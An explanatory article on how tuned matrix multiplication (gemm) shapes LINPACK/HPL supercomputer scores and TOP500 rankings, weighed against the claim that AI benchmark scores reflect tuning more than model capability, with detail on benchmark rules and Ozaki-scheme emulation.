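# LINPACK's tuned matrix multiplication and what AI benchmark scores measure

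## What LINPACK and AI benchmarks measure

The LINPACK benchmark measures how fast a computer solves a large system of linear equations, in arithmetic operations per second. The TOP500 list has used it since 1993 to rank the world's fastest supercomputers. Most AI benchmarks give a trained model a set of tasks and report the share it gets right, which people read as a measure of what the model can do.

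Nearly all the arithmetic in a LINPACK run happens in one matrix multiplication routine, and hardware vendors work hard to make their own versions of it fast. Language models also spend most of their arithmetic on multiplying matrices, using software that engineers have tuned for particular chips. Someone who distrusts LINPACK scores as a measure of machines because of such tuning might also distrust AI scores as a measure of models. Whether that is fair depends on what each score measures.

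### Solving equations against the clock

The linear system 2u + v = 5 and u + 3v = 10 is small enough to solve by hand. Subtracting half of the first equation from the second eliminates u and leaves 2.5v = 7.5, so v = 3 and u = 1. The compact way to write any such system is Ax = b, where A is the matrix of coefficients, x holds the unknowns and b holds the right-hand sides.

LINPACK does the same thing with a "dense" matrix of random numbers, meaning one with hardly any zeros, at whatever size suits the machine. *Frequently Asked Questions on the Linpack Benchmark and Top500*, from the online mathematical software library Netlib, lists a run of about 1.77 million equations on IBM's Blue Gene/L, the fastest machine of 2005 and 2006. The score is a fixed count of operations, which depends only on the number of equations, divided by the time the solution took. It is measured in flop/s, or floating-point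 operations per second, where each operation is one addition or multiplication of 64-bit numbers.

Most entrants to the TOP500 run a program called HPL (High Performance Linpack). After solving the linear system Ax = b, HPL checks that Ax is close enough to b. A result must pass this check to qualify, but a more accurate solution does not raise the score.

The list gives two speeds for each machine. Rmax is the speed it reached on the benchmark, and Rpeak is the theoretical maximum calculated from its hardware. In Netlib's example, a processor that runs at 1.5 billion cycles per second and completes four operations per cycle has a peak of 6 billion flop/s, which no program can exceed. The current leader is LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) put its Rmax at 2.198 exaflop/s (billion billion operations per second), about 80% of its Rpeak of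 2.736 exaflop/s. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reported that it kept first place in November with the same score.

TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* states that no single number can reflect a system's overall performance, and that the LINPACK score reflects how well a dedicated machine solves dense linear equations. For example, LineShine leads on HPL, but TOP500 ranked it fourth on HPL-MxP, a variant that allows lower-precision arithmetic, with less than half the speed of the American machine El Capitan.

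### Kernels, gemm and the BLAS

A kernel, in this context, is a small routine that does one heavy calculation and that engineers write for particular hardware. A routine that multiplies two matrices on one model of graphics chip is a kernel. (The word has nothing to do with the kernel of an operating system.)

The most important kernel here is matrix multiplication, known as gemm, for general matrix multiply. Each entry in the product of two matrices combines a row of the first with a column of the second, multiplying their entries in pairs and adding the results. For the row (1, 2) and the column (5, 7), the entry is 1×5 + 2×7 = 19. Multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices this way takes eight multiplications and four additions. DGEMM is the version for 64-bit numbers, where the D stands for double precision.

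Tuning a gemm mostly means improving the order of the work, because there isn't much room to improve the arithmetic itself. A processor can multiply numbers far faster than it can fetch them from main memory, so a good gemm cuts the matrices into blocks, keeps a block in the small fast memory next to the processor, and uses it as often as possible before fetching the next. The best block size differs from chip to chip, so someone has to find it for each one. A finely tuned gemm produces the same matrix as a crude one, apart from tiny rounding differences, but much faster.

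Gemm belongs to a standard set of routines called the BLAS (Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms). The standard specifies what each routine computes but not how. A simpler routine in the set, DAXPY, multiplies one list of numbers by a constant and adds the result to another list. A program that calls the BLAS will run on any machine that has a version of them, and will run fast if that version is good. Netlib offers a free reference version but recommends it only if all else fails, because nobody has optimised it; the fast versions come from computer vendors or specialist software firms. *The LINPACK Benchmark* (Dongarra, Luszczek and Petitet, 2002) says that so many TOP500 entrants use HPL because it leaves matrix multiplication to outside BLAS routines, which the vendor supplies and has tuned very well for the machine.

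AI software, like LINPACK, relies on matrix multiplication tuned for the chip it runs on. NVIDIA and AMD each supply a tuned BLAS for their own graphics chips, although AI work mostly uses shorter number formats than LINPACK's 64 bits.

### How a language model produces an answer

To run a language model, the software first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, the software multiplies them by matrices of fixed numbers, called parameters or "weights", that were set during training. Each layer also has a step called attention, which mixes in information from earlier tokens and is mostly matrix multiplication too. After the last layer, one more matrix multiplication produces a raw score for every token in the vocabulary.

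The model's raw scores z are converted into probabilities by dividing exp(zᵢ) for each token i by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens j. Suppose the model is about to name its choice in a multiple-choice question, and the raw scores are 3 for "B", 2 for "C" and 0 for "A" and "D", with every other token's probability negligible. The four probabilities are then about 68% for "B", 25% for "C" and 3% each for "A" and "D". The software picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure until the model produces a token that marks the end. Under greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token, here "B". More often it draws at random according to the probabilities, usually after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened them. With the probabilities above, the same model will choose "C" on about one run in four, so its test score will vary between runs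 even when nothing has been changed.

The arithmetic is easy to estimate. GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for any one token, according to MLCommons (2026), the industry body that runs the MLPerf speed tests. Each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so one token takes about 10 billion operations and an answer of 1,250 tokens takes about 13 trillion. Almost all of these operations are part of matrix multiplications.

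However, when a model generates text for a single user, each weight matrix is multiplied by only one list of numbers at a time, and fetching the weights from memory takes longer than the arithmetic. When a company serves many users at once, its software stacks their lists side by side into a matrix, and the calculation becomes a matrix-matrix multiplication, or gemm.

### Two things called an AI benchmark

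People use "AI benchmark" for two quite different kinds of test, and much of the LINPACK comparison's plausibility comes from confusing them.

One kind of AI benchmark measures how fast hardware runs a given model. MLPerf Inference is the best-known example, and its result is a rate, as LINPACK's is. In the round that MLCommons published in spring 2026, NVIDIA reported 1,046,150 tokens per second for GPT-OSS 120B in the "offline" scenario, which measures throughput on work processed in bulk. The timed task is deliberately routine. The model summarises health articles at low reasoning effort. Accuracy counts only as a pass mark. Under MLCommons's rules, a system must also score at least 82.92% on a set of competition mathematics problems, 84.68% on a coding set and 74.95% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Exceeding those marks doesn't improve a system's result. HPL's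 check on its solution to Ax = b is also pass or fail.

The other kind measures what a model can do and reports an accuracy score, the share of tasks done correctly. GPQA-Diamond is used here too, but now its accuracy score is the main result. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many such tests, describes the procedure. The test has 198 questions, each with four possible answers. The evaluator puts each question into a template that tells the model how to reply, sends it to the model, and uses a simple text search to find the chosen letter in the response. A model that gets 150 questions right scores 75.8%, and each question is worth about half a point. Response time doesn't affect the score, as long as the answers arrive before any time limit. For coding tests, the evaluator instead runs the model's code against a set of software tests.

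Even a test as plain as GPQA-Diamond leaves some choices to whoever runs it. Epoch AI compared four popular programs for running the test and found that their prompt templates were worded differently and their default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1.

The inference stack and the scaffold sit between a trained model and its score. The inference stack is everything that runs the model: chips, kernels, number format, serving software and all the settings. Two companies can run the same model on different stacks. For example, one might serve GPT-OSS 120B on NVIDIA chips with a program called vLLM, and the other might serve the same weights on AMD chips with a rival program, SGLang. A scaffold, such as Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, is the software around the model that gives it prompts, tools and repeated turns. A model alone can only write text, but a scaffold lets it work on a bug by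 opening the project's files, trying a change, running the tests, reading the error messages and trying again.

The effect of tuning is easy to see in a speed score. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* credits software changes alone with raising the throughput of one of its systems by up to 2.7 times between two rounds. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reported a further gain of up to 1.6 times from NVIDIA's software work in the next round. These are a vendor's best cases. They are gains in tokens per second, so nobody would conclude from them that the models had become better at science.

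### The argument in numbered steps

Spelled out, the case against AI scores runs like this:

1. A LINPACK score depends mainly on one routine, gemm, which vendors tune.
2. So the score reflects the tuning more than the machine.
3. AI scores also depend on tuned kernels, on scaffolds and on hardware-specific code.
4. That dependence is of the same kind as LINPACK's, and it is larger than the differences between models.

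Conclusion: AI scores reflect tuning more than capability.

The first premise is about one machine at a time, and an experiment could settle it by running HPL on a machine with the vendor's gemm and then with the unoptimised reference version. The premise is true if the score falls sharply with the reference version and false if it hardly changes, which could happen if the network between the processors was already limiting the speed.

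The "so" in premise 2 doesn't follow, because a score can depend heavily on tuning and still rank machines by their hardware if all the vendors tune about equally well. The ranking depends on how much the quality of tuning varies across the list compared with how much the hardware varies, and the ratio of Rmax to Rpeak gives a rough way to judge this. LineShine reaches 80% of its peak, so perfect software could raise its score by at most about a quarter. For premise 2 to be true, the percentage of peak achieved would have to differ between machines by more than the peaks themselves do. A buyer who gets the vendor's gemm along with the hardware may also reasonably count it as part of "the machine".

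Premise 3 combines several claims, and one could be true without the others. Each can be tested by holding the trained model fixed, changing only the factor in question, and checking whether the score changes by more than it would on a plain rerun. NVIDIA's figures nearly establish that software in general affects speed scores. An effect on accuracy scores is much less obvious. A kernel that produces the same numbers faster does not by itself correct a wrong answer, so any effect on accuracy must come from something else, such as rounding, faults or time limits. A scaffold can affect accuracy far more directly because it changes the information the model receives and the actions it can take.

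Premise 4 makes two claims, one about kind and one about size. Tuning gemm changes how soon LINPACK reaches the solution but not the solution itself, so "the same kind" would be true if AI tuning also raised the score without changing the substance of the work. It would be false if the things that move accuracy scores do so by changing the answers. Checking the claim about size requires figures in the same unit, percentage points on the same benchmark, and an allowance for chance. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, that spread was not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much. The relative size of a setup effect also depends on which models are compared. A five-point effect would be larger than a two-point gap between close rivals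 but small next to a forty-point gap between a new model and an old one.

Premises 1 and 2 supply the analogy, but the argument depends on premises 3 and 4, because LINPACK could measure hardware well while AI scores mostly reflected tuning, or the reverse. The conclusion also requires that the setup differ from one model to the next, which none of the four premises establishes. If an evaluator runs every model through the same scaffold on the same stack, a large setup effect may move all the scores together without changing their order.

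## How one matrix-multiply routine shapes a LINPACK score

HPL solves Ax = b by LU factorisation, which is ordinary elimination with a record of its steps. In the earlier example, 2u + v = 5 and u + 3v = 10, elimination subtracts half of the first row from the second. LU factorisation stores the result as two triangular matrices, L and U, whose product is A. L has the rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 1), where 0.5 is the multiple of the first row that was subtracted. U has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 2.5), the coefficients left after elimination. Two quick passes then solve the system. Solving Ly = b gives y = (5, 7.5), and solving Ux = y gives v = 3 and u = 1.

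Solving a system of N equations takes about (2/3)N³ + 2N² additions and multiplications. The N³ term comes from the factorisation and makes up nearly all of the count when N is in the millions.

HPL also swaps rows. Before eliminating a column, it finds the largest entry left in that column and moves its row to the top, to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. This "partial pivoting" adds almost no arithmetic. But on a supercomputer, the rows are stored across thousands of separate computers, called nodes, so swapping them means sending data over a network.

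### Eliminating in blocks

The obvious program eliminates one column at a time. HPL takes b columns at once and repeats the same round of three steps:

1. Factor the panel, which is the leftmost b columns of the matrix that remains. This is elimination as before, on a tall, thin matrix, with all the searching for pivot rows.
2. Apply the row swaps to the columns on the right of the panel, and solve a small triangular system to get the next b rows of U.
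3. Update everything else. The new columns of L form a tall matrix b entries wide, and the new rows of U form a wide matrix b entries high. HPL multiplies the two and subtracts the product from the rest of the matrix. This multiplication is the call to gemm.

The next round works on the remaining matrix, which has b fewer rows and b fewer columns. With a 4-by-4 matrix and b = 2, the first round factors a 4-by-2 panel, solves for a 2-by-2 block of U, and subtracts the product of two 2-by-2 blocks. The second round only factors the remaining 2-by-2 matrix.

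Real runs are longer. *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (Goto, Ibeid and colleagues, 2026) describes how Intel and Argonne National Laboratory ran HPL on Aurora, an American machine ranked fourth on the TOP500. They used N = 28,773,888 and b = 384, so the run took 74,932 rounds.

Working in blocks postpones the subtractions for b columns so that one matrix multiplication can do them all. This doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic, but processors can multiply matrices much faster than they can do the same operations one vector at a time.

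### Why gemm runs near peak and DAXPY does not

DAXPY, the routine that adds a multiple of one list of numbers to another, does one multiplication and one addition for each pair of entries. Each pair also requires reading two numbers from memory and writing one back, so DAXPY does two operations for every three memory transfers, however long the lists are. Column-by-column elimination consists almost entirely of such steps, so memory speed determines how fast it runs on a large matrix, and better programming can't do much to change that.

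Gemm does much more arithmetic for each number it handles. Multiplying two 100-by-100 matrices takes about 2 million operations but involves only 30,000 numbers, counting the result, or about 67 operations per number. With 200-by-200 matrices, that figure doubles. Multiplying a matrix by a single vector uses each matrix entry in only one multiplication and one addition, however large the matrix is.

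A gemm only gets this benefit if its blocks fit in the cache, the fast memory next to the processor. A crude version fetches the same numbers from main memory repeatedly, so memory speed limits it, as it does DAXPY. Vendors put so much effort into gemm in particular because a good version is much faster than a bad one.

Kazushige Goto, first author of the Aurora paper, became known for closing that gap. In the 2000s he wrote the inner loops of a BLAS library by hand in assembly language for one processor after another. The widely used open-source library OpenBLAS descends from his GotoBLAS. LineShine, the current leader of the TOP500, has its own acceleration library that is compatible with OpenBLAS, according to Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026).

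### Gemm's share of the arithmetic

When n rows and columns remain at the start of a round, factoring the panel takes about b²n operations, the triangular solve takes about b²n more, and the gemm takes about 2bn².

Over the whole run, n shrinks from N to zero in steps of b. Adding up n over all the rounds gives about N²/(2b), and adding up n² gives about N³/(3b). The totals are therefore:

- gemm: 2b × N³/(3b) = (2/3)N³
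- panels: b² × N²/(2b) = bN²/2
- triangular solves: the same again, bN²/2

Operations outside gemm total bN², which is 1.5b/N of the overall (2/3)N³. For the Aurora run, that share is 1.5 × 384 / 28,773,888, or about 0.002% (one operation in 50,000).

The share is so small only because N is so large. With 1,000 equations and a block size of 32, the formula gives almost 5%, and with 100 equations it gives nearly half. TOP500 entrants choose N themselves, and generally pick the largest matrix that fits in memory. Dongarra reports N = 37,647,359 for LineShine. At eight bytes per entry, that matrix takes up 11.3 million of the machine's roughly 13 million gigabytes of memory. The run needed about 3.6 × 10²² operations, which takes 4.5 hours at LineShine's score of 2.198 exaflop/s.

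A larger N raises the measured speed. Running HPL on the same 64 nodes of a Compaq cluster, Dongarra and colleagues got 26 billion operations per second with 5,000 equations and 67.5 billion with 53,000.

### Gemm's share of the time

Gemm accounts for a smaller share of the running time than of the arithmetic, because the operations outside it run more slowly and sending a row across the network takes time without involving any arithmetic.

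Aurora's graphics chips (GPUs) do the gemm, while its ordinary processors factor the panels, solve the triangular systems and manage the messages. In Goto and colleagues' simple model of each round, gemm time is proportional to n²b, and the time for swapping rows and broadcasting the panel is proportional to nb. When half of the rows and columns are gone, the gemm takes a quarter as long as at the start but the swaps and broadcasts still take half as long, so they must eventually become the slower part.

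Measurements from the 9,234-node run show that gemm took the most time per round early on. Row swapping overtook it later, at about the point where the machine's speed began to fall. The paper describes gemm as dominating the runtime as a whole, but it gives only curves, without percentages.

In *Optimizing High-Performance Linpack for Exascale Accelerated Architectures* (2023), Chalmers, Kurzak and colleagues at AMD ran the company's version of HPL on a single node of Crusher, a test system for the American machine Frontier. Each of the node's four GPUs could do 49 trillion operations per second (49 teraflop/s) in gemm, so the node's limit was 196 teraflop/s. It ran at about 175 in the early rounds and averaged 153 over the full run, or 78% of the limit.

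The early rounds ran so fast because the software overlaps the slow steps with the GPUs' work. As soon as a round has updated the columns that will form the next panel, the ordinary processor starts factoring them while the GPUs finish the rest of the update. For roughly the first half of the rounds, the GPUs never had to wait, and they spent 95% of their active time in gemm. Later, the updates took less time than the panel work and the messages, so the GPUs had to wait and the speed dropped.

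Since nearly all the arithmetic is gemm, a run that averages 78% of the gemm rate must spend at least about 78% of its time on gemm. For all of Frontier, a score of 1.353 exaflop/s on 9,408 nodes comes to 144 teraflop/s per node, or 73% of the same gemm rate. (AMD may have improved its gemm since 2023, in which case the true share for Frontier is lower.) So gemm takes perhaps three quarters of the time on these machines, a lot less than 99.998%.

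A faster gemm raises the score more when gemm takes up a larger share of the run time. Suppose gemm takes 90 minutes of a 100-minute run and a vendor makes it 10% faster. The run now takes 10 + 90/1.1 = 91.8 minutes, and the score rises by 8.9%. If gemm's share were 78%, the gain would be 7.6%. In practice the gain would be a little smaller, because a faster gemm leaves less computation time to overlap with sending messages. At the same 78% share, a gemm three times slower would reduce the score to 39% of what it was.

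Premise 1 is that a LINPACK score depends mainly on gemm, which vendors tune. On this evidence it's true, though for about a quarter of the time the network and the rest of the software determine the speed.

### How the rules came to allow tuning

LINPACK was written as a library of Fortran routines for solving linear equations, and Dongarra and colleagues call the original benchmark "in some sense, an accident". The library's 1979 users' guide had an appendix listing how long 23 computers took to solve a system of 100 equations. Readers could estimate the time for a bigger problem by scaling with the cube of its size, so 1,000 equations would take about 1,000 times as long. The authors chose 100 equations because the matrix has 10,000 entries, about as many as most computers of the time could be expected to hold.

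The list of computers grew over the years, "more as a hobby than anything else", and the benchmark split into three tests with different rules about tuning.

The 100-equation test allows no changes to the code, so only the compiler, which translates Fortran into machine instructions, may optimise it. In the 1,000-equation test, entrants can do nearly anything, including rewriting the solver or replacing the algorithm, as long as the official program generates the matrix and the answer passes its accuracy check. Dongarra and colleagues explain that vendors' own code could run much faster than anything a compiler produced, and that the larger test reflects this. The last test, used for the TOP500, also lets entrants choose the number of equations.

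The effect of the rules shows up in their results for a 2.53 GHz Pentium 4, an ordinary desktop processor of 2002:

| Test on the Pentium 4 | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|
| 100 equations, code unchanged | 23.5% |
| 1,000 equations, free tuning | 46% |
| DGEMM alone | 69% |

The free-tuning result is about twice the fixed-code result, and DGEMM alone is about three times as fast as the fixed code. Some of that difference comes from the larger problem rather than tuning, because a processor can reuse data less with small matrices. A fair guess is that tuning made the code two or three times as fast on this chip, though that is probably an overestimate.

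The 100-equation test bans tuning, but its scores still depend on software, which suits some machines better than others. The NEC SX-5, a Japanese supercomputer processor with a peak of 8,000 million operations per second, managed only 856 million on the test. The Pentium 4, a desktop chip with a lower peak of 5,060 million, reached 1,190 million. Few buyers with large systems of equations to solve would have concluded that the Pentium 4 was the better machine, because the test ran old code on a problem too small to make good use of the NEC's hardware.

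Vendors' tuning also varied over time. DGEMM reached 73% of peak on a 550 MHz Pentium III but only 64% on the first Pentium 4 in Dongarra and colleagues' comparison, and on IBM's processors it fell from 86% on the Power3 to 67% on the Power4. The researchers attributed these drops partly to caches that were too small for the faster chips and partly to libraries that lagged behind the hardware. A score taken soon after a chip's release may therefore understate what the chip can do.

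### How Aurora reached an exaflop

Aurora's LINPACK score rose by 73% between November 2023 and May 2024, from 0.585 to 1.012 exaflop/s, so its progress is a good test of how much tuning matters on a modern machine.

Most of the increase in the score between the two runs came from added hardware. The second run used 9,234 nodes, 70% more than the first run's 5,439, while the speed per node rose about 2%, from 107.6 to 109.6 teraflop/s. Keeping the speed per node steady while adding nodes is an achievement, because a bigger machine has to send more messages. A single node running alone reached 139 teraflop/s, and the nodes in the second run averaged 78.8% of that.

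The engineers tuned gemm, and Aurora's GPUs run a modified version of the matrix multiplication in Intel's oneMKL library. But Goto and colleagues spend most of their paper on other changes. They placed each process close to its GPU and network card. They gave row swaps one network card on each processor and left the other three to broadcasts, so that the two wouldn't compete. Runs had stalled because a delay on one node held up many others, so they changed how nodes exchange messages during part of the panel step.

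How much each change contributed is unknown, because time on the whole machine was too scarce to test them one by one. The paper marks which choices rest on measurement, which on experience and which on reasoning alone, but it doesn't compare the modified gemm with the standard one. It does show that "tuning" a LINPACK run covers a lot more than gemm. Similarly, the version of HPL with which Frontier first passed one exaflop/s in 2022 included communication improvements from the machine's manufacturer, HPE, as well as AMD's own work.

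### Premise 2 across the whole list

Across the list as a whole, LINPACK scores reflect the machine far more than the tuning, contrary to premise 2.

The machine in 500th place on the November 2026 list scored 2.857 petaflop/s (a petaflop/s is a thousandth of an exaflop/s), according to the Russian trade-press report *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (ServerNews, 2026). LineShine's score is about 770 times higher. If gemm took up all of LineShine's time and someone replaced it with a version 20 times slower, a far larger slowdown than any in the Pentium 4 results, LineShine would still score about 110 petaflop/s, and only 27 machines on the list reach 100 petaflop/s.

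Nobody enters the TOP500 with a gemm that bad. The percentage of peak speed each machine reaches sets a rough limit on how much tuning differs between entrants. The data file for the June 2026 list (Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2026) gives every machine's score and peak, and the first 19 machines and the last nine reach between 45% and 82% of peak. That range is less than a factor of two, and it includes differences in network and design as well as in software.

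TOP500 (2026) announced that the ten leading machines did not change between June and November, so the June figures are still good for these:

| Machine | Score (petaflop/s) | Peak (petaflop/s) | Share of peak | Place among the ten by peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 | 2,736 | 80% | 2 |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 2,821 | 64% | 1 |
| Frontier | 1,353 | 2,056 | 66% | 3 |
| Aurora | 1,012 | 1,980 | 51% | 4 |
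| JUPITER Booster | 1,000 | 1,226 | 82% | 5 |
| HPC7 | 572 | 861 | 66% | 6 |
| Eagle | 561 | 847 | 66% | 7 |
| HPC6 | 478 | 607 | 79% | 8 |
| Fugaku | 442 | 537 | 82% | 10 |
| Alps | 435 | 575 | 76% | 9 |

Ranking these machines by peak speed, which ignores software, would swap first place with second and ninth with tenth but leave the rest of the order unchanged.

Percentages of peak need some care because the peaks aren't all comparable. TOP500 (2026) calculates Rpeak from a processor's advertised clock rate, which may differ from its actual rate. HPC6 and Frontier use the same AMD chips, but HPC6 reaches 79% of its peak and Frontier only 66%. Their scores per core differ by only 2%. Most of the gap in percentages comes from Frontier's peak, which is 17% higher per core for nominally the same hardware.

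A low percentage of peak can also result from time lost to communication rather than from poor tuning. Tuolumne, a smaller machine at the same laboratory as El Capitan and with the same chips and network, reaches 72% of peak, while El Capitan reaches 64%. El Capitan probably loses more time to communication because it is almost ten times the size, since the laboratory is unlikely to have given its flagship the worse gemm. Near the bottom of the June list, a cluster in China with a peak of 5.68 petaflop/s scored about the same as an Indian weather institute's machine with a peak of 3.75. The Chinese cluster connects its nodes by 10-gigabit Ethernet, and the Indian machine has a much faster network. In cases like this, the percentage of peak reflects the quality of the hardware, which is part of what a buyer would want to know.

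### Premise 2 for close neighbours

The conclusion is different for machines with adjacent ranks. According to ServerNews, a machine needed 55.81 petaflop/s to make the top 50 in November and 22.74 petaflop/s to make the top 100. Scores across those fifty places therefore differ by a factor of less than 2.5, and the average gap between one place and the next is only about 1.8%.

On that scale, a 10% faster gemm would move a machine up about four places. If gemm takes 78% of the running time on the machine in 50th place, a gemm three times slower would cut that machine's score to about 22 petaflop/s and leave it just outside the top 100.

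Gaps near the top can be just as small. Aurora leads JUPITER Booster, the fastest machine in Europe, by 1.2%. If gemm also takes about 78% of JUPITER's time, its engineers could close the gap by speeding up gemm by 1.5%. A better network setting could also close it. Such improvements count because TOP500 accepts new measurements of machines already on the list. TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) records new results for both El Capitan and JUPITER, though a new result can also reflect added hardware. A 1.2% lead is very weak evidence of which machine has the better hardware, and the peaks would suggest a much larger gap, since Aurora's is more than 60% higher.

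LineShine, in first place, scores 22% more than El Capitan, although El Capitan's listed peak is 3% higher. Dongarra gives El Capitan a slightly lower peak, 2.74 exaflop/s, which would make the two peaks about equal. Either way, LineShine leads because it achieves a larger share of its peak.

Tuning could explain some of LineShine's lead. Dongarra describes a matrix multiplication for its processors that runs between 1.11 and 1.75 times as fast as the vendor library, though he doesn't say whether the HPL run used it. No routine can exceed a chip's peak, so wherever the gain was 1.75 times, the library must have been running below 58% of peak, too slow to support a run at 80%. LineShine's design may also matter. It has no separate GPUs, because its processors contain their own matrix units, so it avoids the traffic between processor and GPU that engineers on other machines work hard to hide.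 Fugaku in Japan also has no GPUs and reaches 82%, but JUPITER has them and does as well as Fugaku. The published figures don't show how much of LineShine's lead comes from software.

Three machines in the June list, all using NVIDIA's H200 GPU, are the best evidence that close rankings can depend on something besides the chips. Maximus-02 in Buffalo has a slightly higher peak than ISEG2 in Amsterdam and the same generation of network, but ISEG2 scored 30% more. ABCI 3.0 in Japan did even better for its size, scoring 45% more per core than Maximus-02. Maximus-02 also ran a somewhat smaller problem for its size, which may explain a little of the gap, but nothing in the list explains the rest. If Maximus-02 had matched ABCI's speed per core, it would have placed 13th instead of 18th.

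## Which kinds of tuning speed benchmarks allow

A faster gemm speeds up other programs besides LINPACK, so a buyer has little reason to mind that it also raises the machine's score. Other tuning speeds up only the benchmark. Vendors can also replace the benchmark's task with an easier one and keep the name. Benchmark organisers have rules about all of this, but the rules don't always allow and forbid the same things a buyer would.

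### Tuning that helps only the benchmark

The SPEC CPU 2026 suites contain 52 processor tests from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry body. Testers supply the machine and the compiler, but mostly may not modify the programs' source code, so much of the tuning is done in the compiler. SPEC forbids "benchmark specials", meaning methods that are "artificially or narrowly tuned to a SPEC benchmark" and wouldn't reasonably apply to independently written, real-world code.

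SPEC uses two objective tests to decide whether a method is a special. Under the first, a method is a special if it recognises the benchmark by something like a file name, if the compiler contains parts of the benchmark's code or data, or if the method needs information that could only have come from the benchmark. Under the second, a method is not a special if it makes some independently written, real-world program more than 1.75% faster, comparing the median of ten runs with the method on and off. If a method meets both tests or neither, SPEC relies on judgement, considering, for example, whether the conditions that trigger the method are too specific for any real program to meet.

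The 1.75% threshold is low. A compiler trick that made a benchmark 40% faster and one real program 2% faster would pass, as long as it didn't count as a special under the first test.

SPEC's first suite, from 1989, showed that tuning can make a benchmark misleading even when the same technique speeds up real programs. The suite included matrix300, a program that multiplied 300-by-300 matrices in simple loops. Compilers learned to rearrange those loops into blocks, the technique that makes a good gemm fast, and some machines' scores on the program rose several times over. This large gain on one short loop had begun to distort an average that buyers read as general speed. SPEC dropped matrix300 from its 1992 suite.

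A vendor's gemm is legitimate by SPEC's tests because anyone who buys the machine can use it in their own programs. Some of the tuning on Aurora is more doubtful. Dividing the network cards between row swaps and broadcasts suits the messages HPL sends but probably helps few other programs. TOP500 has no equivalent rule against software that helps only HPL, but it disqualifies any system designed specifically to solve the Linpack problem or assembled only to get on the list.

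A benchmark can also publish two results. HPC Challenge, a suite of supercomputer tests, requires a baseline run from every entrant and accepts an optimised run as well. Even the baseline may use certain tuned libraries if the entrant discloses them.

### What HPL entrants may not change

TOP500 restricts software to keep the task the same for every entrant. Entrants must use LU factorisation with partial pivoting, and the solution must take (2/3)N³ operations, plus lower-order terms, in 64-bit arithmetic. TOP500 names three methods that these rules exclude, and says the rules are meant to keep results comparable across all computers.

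The first is fast matrix multiplication, such as Strassen's method. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, though it requires more additions. The entries can themselves be large matrices, so a program can use the method again for each of the seven multiplications. Applying it twice reduces 64 multiplications to 49.

HPL calculates scores from a fixed operation count, so a score obtained with Strassen's method would include multiplications the machine had skipped. If LineShine spent all its running time in gemm and the method's extra additions took no time, two rounds of Strassen would raise its score from 80% of peak to 105%. The method can save users time on large matrices, although its rounding errors are larger. TOP500 excludes it because the score would no longer measure how fast the machine does arithmetic.

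The second excluded method is to solve the system in low precision and then refine the answer. Suppose a low-precision solution to 2u + v = 5 and u + 3v = 10 gives u = 1.1 and v = 2.9. The left-hand sides then equal 5.1 and 9.8, so they need to change by −0.1 and 0.2. Solving the same system with −0.1 and 0.2 on the right gives corrections of −0.1 for u and 0.1 for v, and the answer becomes u = 1 and v = 3. If the corrections were 5% off, an error of about 0.005 would remain, and another round would shrink it.

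The method saves time by computing the LU factors once, in low precision, and reusing them in each round of refinement. The factorisation takes (2/3)N³ operations, and each round adds only a few N². The final answer can be as accurate as HPL's, though very little of the arithmetic uses 64-bit numbers.

The third exclusion covers methods that use integers to emulate floating-point arithmetic in software. It is now the most disputed of the three, because some new chips multiply matrices much faster by emulation than with their own 64-bit units.

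### How the Ozaki scheme emulates a 64-bit gemm

AI chips multiply short numbers far faster than long ones. NVIDIA's B200 GPU peaks at 4,500 trillion operations per second in 8-bit formats and 40 trillion in 64-bit, according to *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026). Because the 8-bit peak is about 112 times higher, replacing one 64-bit matrix multiplication with dozens of 8-bit ones can save time.

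The Ozaki scheme does this in three steps, which Mukunoki (2025), in *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic*, calls slicing, computation and accumulation. As a decimal example, suppose the hardware can multiply only two-digit numbers, and we want to multiply the row (1234, 5607) by the column (2143, 3012).

1. Split each number into short pieces. The row becomes a high slice (12, 56) and a low slice (34, 7). The column becomes (21, 30) and (43, 12).
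2. Multiply every slice of the row by every slice of the column. High times high gives 12×21 + 56×30 = 1,932. The two mixed products are 1,188 and 924, and low times low gives 1,546. There is no rounding, because the pieces are short enough for the hardware to hold each sum exactly.
3. Shift the results to their proper places and add them up: 1,932×10,000 + (1,188 + 924)×100 + 1,546 = 19,532,746. This is the exact answer.

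A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits. Storing them in ordinary signed 8-bit integers takes eight slices, because each slice uses one bit for its sign. In *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores*, Schwarz, Anders and colleagues (2025) describe an encoding developed at NVIDIA that needs only seven. This reduces the number of matrix multiplications from at most 64 to at most 49, and software can skip those whose contributions are too small to affect the result. The 8-bit floating-point format FP8 holds fewer significant bits per slice, so it needs more multiplications. Mukunoki counts 121 for most matrix sizes.

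The scheme works less well when the numbers in a row differ greatly in size, because they must all share one scale, as the two numbers in the example did. If that row also contained 0.001234, the slices would have to extend six decimal places further down to keep its digits, and each extra slice adds multiplications.

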